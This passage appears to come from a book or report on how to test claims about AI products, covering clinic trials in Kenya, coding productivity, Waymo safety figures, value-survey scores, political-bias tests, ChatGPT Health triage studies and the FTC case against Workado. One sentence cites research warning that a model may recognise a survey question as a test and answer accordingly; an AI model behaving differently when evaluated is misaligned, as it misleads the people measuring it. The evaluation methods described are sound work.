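AI companies sometimes test a product with the organisation that uses it. OpenAI did so with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if all seems well, a yellow one for advice and a red one for a possible danger. The clinician must acknowledge a red light before continuing.

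*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Penda and OpenAI employed nearly all the authors. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care.

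Patients reported much less of a difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, and chance could explain that gap. The doctors' ratings were also a proxy for good care, and because AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, some visits may have been rated higher without the patient getting better treatment. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings, so using an AI to grade the visits would have made the tool look better.

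*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later Kenyan trial, tested the same tool in 16 Penda clinics, with patient outcomes as its main measure. Researchers from Kenya, Britain and the health organisation PATH worked with Penda staff on the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failures.

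Those raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the adjusted result shows about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The difference may arise because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients in the trial saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw comparison partly reflects where people went, so the adjusted result accounts for the clinic and the clinician. Its range still runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more.

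The notes improved again, and clinicians with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But the trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure, and patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged about 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. As in the Oxford trial, good advice often only partly changed what people did.

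Some benefits are hard to see within fourteen days. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed and began treating. The child could benefit for decades, but that benefit might never have appeared in a two-week measure of treatment failure. One case also cannot show how often the tool helps, or whether another clinician would have heard the same murmur unaided.

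Penda could fairly say that clinicians with the tool kept better notes and recorded more appropriate plans, and that the trial found no sign of harm, but it could not yet claim that patients recover better.

### More code, fewer extra releases

The choice of measure matters just as much at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 software developers at a company that had ordered staff to double their output with AI. The developers doubled their pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and the share that colleagues later undid did not rise.

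That suggests the extra changes were not obviously worse. But pull requests vary in size, and developers told to double their number could split their work into smaller ones. The company also had no randomly chosen control group, so the effect of its AI tools on the total can't be separated from the effects of its order and other changes the company made.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A team with both increases would put more than twice as much activity into each release. The extra work may have improved the releases, or it may have been waiting for people to review and test it. Either way, a company that advertised the 180% would be describing its customers' activity, when most of them would care more about what they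 finished.

British government departments have tested Microsoft's Copilot on office work. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure comes from a survey of perceived productivity, so it has the usual weaknesses of self-reported data.

The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot with 1,000 licences over the same period and also examined the work. It published the results in 2025:

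| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports and writing emails | Slightly faster | Better |
| Making presentation slides | About seven minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

About 72% of users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time they saved had made the department more productive. Most users had volunteered, and the observed tasks involved few people, so the table is a better guide to what a buyer should check than to Copilot's exact effects. The software has also changed since 2024. The pilot's method is still useful, because a survey alone would not have shown that the slides took less time to make but then needed correcting.

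### What usage logs can and cannot show

Most deployments have no comparison group, but they produce usage logs, which record who used the product, when, and what they typed. Companies already hold these logs for every user, so they can study far more people than a trial could recruit.

Logs are good evidence of what people use a product for. At Maryland, about 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Researchers can also use logs to see which values an assistant expresses in conversation.

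The setting affects what a log contains, though. In Sierra Leone, pupils were trying to understand or practise mathematics in about 91% of conversations and sought direct answers in only 5%, a result Google highlights in its publicity. But the pupils were in class and their teachers had written the opening prompts, so the log partly reflects how the teachers ran the lesson. Another Gemini model classified the conversations. Pupils shared devices, so the researchers could not link conversations to test results.

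Logs cannot show what would have happened without the product, however many conversations they contain. Suppose a woman of 81 tells the health assistant she has chest pain, it tells her to call an ambulance, and she stops typing. The log doesn't show whether she called one, whether she had already decided to, or whether she phoned her son and went to bed instead.

Comparing heavy and light users does not establish whether a product caused the difference in their results. Barshay describes an Arizona study of a mathematics tutor called Goblins, led by the same researcher as the Maryland trial. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used the tutor less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equated this to about three months of learning. But pupils who keep practising may be more motivated,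 and might have done better anyway. Accelerate hopes to pay for a randomised trial to find out.

The same problem affects advertising. Macmillan Learning's *How the AI Tutor Drives Student Success* tells colleges that when students "meaningfully engage" with its tutor, this can lead to significant gains in grades. The company studied its own product with more than 1,200 students at 36 institutions, but such a comparison cannot support a word as strong as "drives". *The Impact of the Addition of an AI Tutor on Learning* (2026), a study of an economics course in New Zealand, is more careful and calls its results associational because access to the tutor was not randomly assigned.

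Logs are more convincing as evidence against a claim than for it. If half of students never open a product, that undermines the company's promise to help every student. The Tennessee records likewise made it hard to credit Khanmigo with the whole gain.

### Waymo and the comparable driver

A company can sometimes build a good comparison group without random assignment. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, counted crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

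Waymo ran the analysis itself, so the word "comparable" needs checking. Suppose another company's cars have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, all on city streets. These invented human figures show how much the choice of comparator can matter:

| Human comparator | Injury crashes per million miles | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All driving in the country, including motorways | 1.0 | 50% |
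| Crashes reported to police on the same cities' streets | 2.0 | 75% |
| The same streets, with an estimate for unreported crashes | 2.5 | 80% |

The first comparison is unfair to the driverless cars, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The second is better but still slightly unfair, because people don't report every minor crash to the police, while American regulators require driverless car companies to report theirs. The third is the fairest if the estimate is right, but an estimate that is too high would make the cars look safer than they are.

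Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used this general approach in a 2025 paper on the company's first 56.7 million miles. They took human crash data from the same cities and types of road, gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drove most, and allowed for unreported crashes. Modest errors in these steps would not remove an advantage as large as 82%.

Human averages include drunk, tired and newly qualified drivers, so Waymo's result does not show that its cars are 82% safer than a careful driver. It also does not show how much safer Waymo's passengers are, because some of them would otherwise have taken a bus. Some outcomes, such as deaths, are still too rare to compare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of very roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would produce only about three deaths.

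The health company would find it harder to build a comparison. Police and insurers record crashes, and miles driven measure exposure, but nobody records each time an older adult wonders whether to see a doctor. The company could ask users for permission to link their data to hospital records and count how many arrived late with a stroke. It would then need to find people without the app who were equally ill, willing to seek care and comfortable with a smartphone. If it planned to launch the app gradually anyway, it could randomly choose which towns got it first and compare their hospital records with those from towns still waiting.

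## Comparing a model's values with a population's

Researchers usually test claims about values, such as HUMAIN's promise that its Arabic chat app is grounded in "our" values, with a value survey comparison. They put questions from an opinion survey to a model and measure how much the distribution of its answers across the options differs from the public's.

Two tests established the method. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and compared nine models with the American public and 60 groups within it. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) then built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in international surveys and used it to compare one of Anthropic's models with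 people in many countries.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can read off the probability of answer A, B, C or D. Consumer products generally hide these probabilities, but a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

### How the score works

Survey options often run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues wanted a near miss to cost less than a complete miss, so they scored each question like this and took the average:

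$\text{score} = 1 - W / (N - 1)$

Here $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of places the public's answers would have to move along the scale to match the model's. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose the public splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 over four options. Three invented models would score as follows:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | $W$ | Score |
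|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model with the public's split reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model that always picks option 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Model that picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |

$W$ for the reversed model is calculated from running totals of the answers, added from the left. At option 1, the public's total is 40% and the model's is 10%, a gap of 30 points. The totals are 70% and 30% at option 2, a gap of 40, and 90% and 60% at option 3, a gap of 30. The gaps add up to 100 points, or an average of one place per person. Dividing that one place by three and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.67.

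The model that always picks option 2 scores higher, at 0.73, though it represents no spread of opinion and 70% of the public disagree with it. The random model scores higher than both without representing anyone's views. A company that advertised "83% aligned with the public" could be describing a random model, so a score needs a baseline to compare it with.

GlobalOpinionQA uses a different measure, one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always said "a fair amount" would score the same as one that always said "not at all". On the ordered scale they would score 0.67 and 0. Scores from two companies are therefore comparable only if both companies used the same formula and questions.

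### What the 2023 tests found

Santurkar and colleagues used 60 real groups of people as a baseline, and every group was closer to the general public in its opinions than any of the nine models was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Every model was a poor match for several groups, including people aged 65 and over, which would have been a warning to anyone selling an assistant to older adults.

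OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained on people's ratings, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. For similarity to the answers of groups from very conservative to very liberal, it scored between 0.66 and 0.72. The older ada, which had no such training, scored between 0.79 and 0.82. A model can score well just by spreading its answers widely, so ada's higher scores don't necessarily mean that it had learned more about Americans' opinions.

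In the international test, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make the model's answers closest to those of Russians. Similarly, an Arabic chat app could produce good Arabic without reflecting its users' views.

Telling the model to answer as a Russian brought its answers closer to Russians' overall, but partly by producing a stereotype. It called sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable" 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of Russians.

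### When the format changes the answer

The models in those tests are long out of date, but companies and researchers still use the method. A more lasting problem is that the result can depend on how the tester asks the questions.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. When the researchers did not insist on a choice, even the most compliant model did not pick an answer for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of these non-answers, 63% contained arguments for both sides.

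The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in a blog post or similar piece. On about one proposition in three, the model had mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in writing. Rewording the multiple-choice question to ask GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved its position on the test's political map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

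Both models still stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the map. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. The test may therefore show which way a model generally leans under forced choice, but it is too unstable to locate the model precisely. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to the setting they tested.

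Changing a question's format can also shift a model's answers by more than countries differ from one another. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models 180 survey questions, sometimes reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries.

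Leaving out a neutral option can make a model look prejudiced. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose whose lives to save, it favoured people from some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. A critic could publish the first result and the company the second, and both would be reporting real answers. The researchers recommend registering the test plan in advance, as medical trials do.

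The way a model's words are selected also affects how closely its answers match a population's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had models explain each answer before giving it. When Mistral 7B always used its most likely next word, its average squared difference from Americans' answers was 0.188, more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069). When it picked among likely words at random, as chat products commonly do, the difference was 0.022, which is within the range between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024).

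People's opinions on different questions tend to be linked. For example, those who want religion to have a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how closely a model reproduced such links. On this measure, the populations of different countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, but Mistral was 1.62 from Americans, even in the setup that best matched their answers to individual questions.

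Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate real differences between models from noise. They tested 12 models on ten questions used to place countries on a map of cultural values. For 42% of valid model-question pairs, the combined variation from wording changes and chance exceeded the differences between models. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

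The 42% is better evidence against ranking models than against surveying them at all. If all models gave similar answers, even modest noise would exceed the differences between them. The results still showed a general lean towards Western values, since all ten models the researchers could place fell in the self-expression half of the map. The other two, including AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic, refused too many questions to be placed.

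The evidence is weak so far for one reply a company might make, that its product adapts to whichever population it serves. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with optimised instructions, the models' answers differed from those people's answers about twice as much as people's answers differed between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave every country similar, middling values, so a model can match a moderate country without using any information about it. Predicting individuals is harder still. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models given a single-answer prompt predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey 14 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a simple lookup based on demographic group.

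### Stated values and conduct

People usually ask chatbots for advice, such as whether to take a job or how to deal with their mother, rather than to fill in a survey. That advice may not follow the values in the model's survey answers.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The models then faced 3,000 situations based on Reddit requests for advice, and chose among actions that each reflected a different value. The correlation between the values they stated and the values they chose was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For 47 Americans who did a shorter version, it was 0.41. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference between people and models may be due to chance.

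The choices of every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average. A company could therefore truthfully say that its assistant chose like the average participant, even if the assistant was a poor guide to what many individual participants would choose.

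The gap between stated values and choices also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models. When they let Llama 3.1 405B answer "depends" or "equal preference" to abstract questions about values, the correlation between its stated values and its forced choices in specific dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they allowed such answers in the dilemmas too, many models' correlations fell to around zero, because the models seldom chose a side. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is hypocritical or has firm principles.

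The task a model is doing can matter more than the wording of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In 77% of cases, a country's ranking on a trait, such as having an interesting culture, differed significantly between at least two tasks. The researchers also calculated trade-offs, such as how many lives in one region a model treated as equal to one in another. The typical figure changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks, though broad priorities were more stable.

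These experiments still mostly measure what a model says it would choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) goes further by making 20 models carry out the tasks they pick. It found that the models had similar preferences about which work to do, but these aren't the same thing as the values in their advice.

To test whether its assistant respects older adults' wish for independence, the health company should use requests that resemble real ones. A daughter might ask whether her father, who has fallen twice, should move into a care home. The company could write 200 such requests, vary the details, and check whether the advice gives his independence as much weight as the survey answers suggested. Realistic requests also reduce the risk, raised in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), that a model will recognise a survey question as a test and answer accordingly.

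### Values in real conversations

A company can also examine the conversations people have already had with its product. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that involved judgement more than fact and had Claude label the values its replies expressed.

Claude found 3,307 different values. The most common were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of conversations, and "professionalism", in 22.9%. Others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of all conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. In many conversations the user expressed no clear values. When the user did express values, Claude supported them about two thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time.

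Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the value labels they checked, but using Claude to judge its own behaviour may still have favoured labels such as "helpfulness". The study also has no population to compare Claude with, because the users had chosen Claude and picked their own topics. The study could refute a claim that Claude always supports its users' values, but not a claim that Claude represents the public's values.

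### Tests of political even-handedness

To test political claims, AI companies have developed methods that check whether a model treats opposing sides alike, rather than whether its opinions resemble the public's.

In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company describes giving six models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Republican policy and one for an essay defending the Democratic alternative. A model does badly if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies:

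| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's grader scored two rivals above Anthropic's own models, which is somewhat reassuring. Its grades also matched GPT-5's on 92% of the pairs the company checked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

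The comparison was not quite between products, because Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their hidden instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without them. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference. The test also used single requests, mostly about American politics, so it provides little evidence about how the models behave in a long conversation or on an election in India.

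OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. A model grades the replies for faults such as presenting political opinions as the responding model's own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI found moderate bias in replies to emotionally charged questions and little elsewhere. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias.

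That last figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 10% of the political responses were biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. An advertiser that uses the figure should disclose this or give the rate among political conversations instead.

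Companies have commercial reasons to publish these scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting Claude's neutrality while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI", and the FTC's proposed statement on accuracy could give companies another reason. But being even-handed is different from representing a population's views. If 90% of a country supports a policy, an even-handed assistant argues equally well for and against it, while an assistant that matched public opinion would favour it nine times in ten.

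### Asking a wider range of people

Another approach is to have people rate the replies and record who those people are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking participants in many countries, including samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States. It links every rating to a profile of the rater and concentrates on subjects where people's values differ.

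The profiles let researchers see disagreements that an average would hide. Suppose 70% of people under 65 prefer a brisk reply and 70% of older people prefer a cautious one. If older people make up a fifth of the sample, 62% of the sample overall prefers the brisk reply. A company that trained its assistant on the overall result would give most of its older users the reply they liked less.

Data like PRISM's could refute a claim that people of every background prefer a product. It cannot show that the preferred reply was better for them, since people often rate flattery highly. PRISM's participants were also English-speaking online workers, so even a sample that matches the population's ages and ethnic groups may leave out people who rarely use a computer. A company selling to Arabic speakers would have to collect its own ratings in Arabic.

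### Opinions, interests and fair treatment

Researchers disagree about how far a model should resemble the public. Durmus and colleagues think that building AI that represents and serves everyone equitably depends critically on knowing whose opinions a model reflects. They worry that a model used by millions could spread one group's outlook and make people's views more alike. Santurkar and colleagues also care about whose views are missing, but they warn developers not to treat their score as a target. A perfect match would reproduce the public's prejudices, and no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

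A model could also get a perfect score by choosing opinions at random in proportion to the public's views, so that an opinion held by 40% of the public went to 40% of users. Each person who asked for advice would then get the opinion of a randomly chosen stranger. Most people would probably be better served by an account of the main views and the reasons for them, but multiple-choice scoring cannot give credit for such an answer.

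Serving people's interests is a different aim from matching their opinions. Suppose a survey found that 45% of older adults would wait a few days before telling anyone about a numb hand. An assistant that matched them would tell nearly half its users with a numb hand to wait, and some of those users would be having a stroke, so the assistant should contradict public opinion in this case.

That argument is weaker when there is no medically correct answer. A man of 88 may prefer staying at home, with a higher risk of dying, to spending his last year in hospital. An assistant that treated a longer life as his only interest would overrule him. It needs to know what he wants, which may differ from the average opinion of people his age. Asking him may not be enough, because *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that an AI predicted people's choices about risk better from their earlier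 choices than from their descriptions of their preferences. But past choices can be mistakes, so he should still make the final decision.

Whether an assistant shares a user's opinions doesn't determine whether it treats her fairly. It could agree with her and still give her worse advice because she writes in dialect. A tester can check for unequal treatment by asking the same question as different users. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does this for political questions, with 2,700 invented users who differ in ideology, race, gender, age and education.

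Which result is right depends on what the product's marketing promises. Gloo's Christian chat product lets users select their faith, so its answers about baptism should change with that selection. A health assistant marketed as fair should give the same advice about sudden numbness whatever the user's race or schooling.

### Which claims each measure could refute

Each measure could refute a different advertisement:

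| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Reflects the nation's views" | Survey comparison in several wordings and formats | The model is consistently further from the public than most groups within the country are |
| "Gives advice based on our values" | Realistic requests for advice | It endorses a value in the survey but regularly advises against it |
| "Always supports your values" | Conversation logs | It often resists or redirects users' values |
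| "Politically even-handed" | Paired requests from opposing sides | One side regularly gets weaker help |
| "Preferred by people of every background" | Ratings linked to participants' profiles | One group clearly prefers a rival |
| "Treats everyone fairly" | The same request from different invented users | Some users get worse advice for no good reason |
| "Benefits every community" | A controlled trial within each community | One community gains less than the margin |

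The last claim is the strictest of the three readings of a population claim, and no survey of the model's opinions could establish it.

HUMAIN could make its claim testable by saying, for instance, "On 100 published questions about family and religion, our app's answers were closer than our main rival's to those of Saudi adults, in all five wordings we tried." An outsider could repeat that test and might get a different result.

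## Outside tests of the product as sold

Anyone with an account can test a consumer AI product. An outside tester signs up as a customer would, asks the kinds of questions customers ask, and scores the replies without the company's help. This tests the product customers get, and the company can't choose which results to publish.

### How to run one

A charity for older people that wants to check the invented health assistant should open ordinary accounts on the free plan and leave the settings alone. API scores often differ from the chat product's, and a company that knew about the test could supply a better version. If an app has a separate version for under-18s, testers need accounts registered at that age to test it.

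For its questions, the charity could then ask 100 older adults to write down what they would type about a recent health worry. Doctors would agree on the right level of care for each question before anyone saw the assistant's reply. With a random sample of real questions, the charity can estimate how often the assistant gives bad advice. Questions that doctors designed to make the assistant fail would expose more faults, but the failure rate on them would be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

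The charity can test whether the assistant treats people differently by sending the same question under several personas and changing one detail at a time. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested the health feature that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. They wrote 60 medical cases and sent each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 conversations. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had given a misleading opinion, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

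Because answers vary between tries, the charity should ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation. It should record the date, plan, country, any version name on the screen and the full reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected all their replies between 9 and 11 January and reported that the product used a version of GPT-5 mini. Doctors should score the replies without knowing which product or persona produced them.

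### What gets in the way

A test result can be out of date before it is published. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says that one study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. That may be true, but readers can check it only if someone runs the test again. Testers could make this possible by publishing most of their questions while withholding some from developers. They could also send the same ten questions every day during the test to detect unannounced updates.

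Personalisation is harder to deal with, because many assistants remember earlier conversations and a new account shows only how the product responds to a new user. A woman who has told the assistant about her heart condition might get better advice than the charity did, or more reassuring advice. Volunteers could send the questions from their own accounts, but the accounts would differ, so the charity would need many volunteers.

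Terms of service often forbid the automated scripts that would speed up a large test, and a company can close the account of anyone who breaks the terms. Typing 960 questions by hand, at two minutes each, takes 32 hours. Some products are also unavailable in some countries. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* tested models through the API because its Australian researchers could not get ChatGPT Health in their region.

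Even a perfect test would show the charity only the assistant's replies, not what users did next. The charity could therefore refute a claim that the assistant gives sound advice, but it could not prove that the assistant helps anyone decide.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the researchers' doctors thought the patient should go to hospital at once. It also recommended more care than necessary, usually a routine appointment, in 65% of replies about people who could safely stay at home.

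The 52% error rate (33 of 64 replies) comes from only four written cases, each used in 16 versions. The cases covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Versions of the same case tend to get similar replies. If half the variation lay between cases, the 64 replies would carry about as much information as seven or eight independent ones, by the formula for trials that assign whole groups.

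Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and found no such errors in 128 replies. Including those replies would cut the error rate from 52% to 17%. The test therefore shows that ChatGPT Health missed some emergencies, but it can't show what share of users' emergencies it misses.

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to DHInsights, the company says the tool is meant for longer conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The researchers asked it for one of four levels of care in a single reply.

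*Evaluation format* gives this objection some support. Its 50% error rate came from other models' free answers to the same four cases, and every reply counted as an error advised same-day care. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free replies told the patient to seek more urgent care if a further condition was met, such as a high glucose reading. A doctor who reviewed some of the replies disagreed that the asthma cases needed immediate hospital care, so part of the 52% may reflect disagreement among doctors.

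Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, easy, because their cases included details that real patients leave out. Participants in the Oxford trial did leave out such details. A chatbot that asks good questions might recover them, but neither side has shown how often ChatGPT Health does. *Evaluation format* suggests writing the patient's answers in advance and letting the chatbot ask its questions before it gives advice, and calls this the most important missing experiment in the field.

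The format of the answers explains another result less convincingly. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which do not lower his risk of suicide. The banner appeared in only four of 14 such cases. It is part of the product, not the model, so testing the model through the API would have missed this fault.

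The one clear effect of the personas was in borderline cases, where the recommendation changed in 13% of replies when the message included someone else's misleading opinion, compared with 3% when it didn't. This matters for the invented assistant, whose users may well type "my daughter says it's nothing". Race and sex had no significant effect, but the results were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer missed cases among Black patients to 14 points more, so OpenAI could not use them to advertise equal treatment.

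### Other health tests from 2026

Two blinded tests compared several companies' models. One, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, used questions about breathing problems. The other, *Large language models for late-life depression*, is closer to the health assistant's audience:

| Test | Recommended too little care |
|---|---|
| Breathing problems, high-risk cases (50 replies per model) | ChatGPT-5.5 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16%, Grok 4.1 22% |
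| Depression in later life, all cases (90 replies per model) | ChatGPT 10%, Gemini 16%, Doubao 22% |

ChatGPT came first in both, but with 50 replies per model, the difference between 8% and 16% is four replies and could easily be chance. In the depression test, even ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 replies checked for one. The company behind the invented assistant should test such cases before launch, since some of its users will be depressed as well as ill.

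*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also asked chatbots to rate their own confidence. They gave a high rating about 96% of the time, including in all 23 replies that recommended too little care for an emergency. Users therefore can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to judge when to ignore its advice. The messages in this test had a median length of 564 words, far more than most people would type, and contained every fact needed for the right answer.

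### Workado's 98%

An AI detector is much easier to test than advice on the right level of medical care, because doctors may disagree about the care but whoever supplies a text to the detector knows who wrote it. Workado advertised that its detector could tell human from AI-generated text "with 98.3% accuracy" and could recognise sources including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. Workado sold the tool mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and for about a year charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

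The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* alleges that Workado neither built nor trained the underlying model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text and did not test the model on the marketing copy its customers were likely to submit.

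Workado had used the students' better result, but they had also published evidence against its advertisement. On a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

The FTC announced the case by saying that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content and "did no better than a coin toss". That is true only of AI-written text. If half the texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the detector must have been right about 96% of the human texts:

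$(53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5$

Flipping a coin would have wrongly flagged half of the human writers. The detector would have been of some use to a student afraid of a false accusation, but almost useless to a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would be caught. The advertised 98% was wrong for human and AI text combined.

The FTC gave the order final approval in August 2025. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence before it makes any claim about how well its detectors work, and must keep that evidence. It also had to email customers about the settlement. Workado paid no money, but each violation could cost it up to $53,088. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

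Another provision, described in the FTC's analysis of the order, requires Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, so outsiders can compare the two. If Workado had posted "tested on research abstracts" beside its original 98% figure, a marketer could have spotted the problem without knowing any statistics.

### A hundred texts would have been enough

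A customer could have disproved the figure in an afternoon. She could have collected 50 pieces of marketing copy published before ChatGPT existed, had several chatbots write 50 more, and run all 100 through the detector. At 98% accuracy, she would expect two errors. The chance of exactly $k$ errors is:

$\binom{100}{k} \times 0.02^k \times 0.98^{100-k}$

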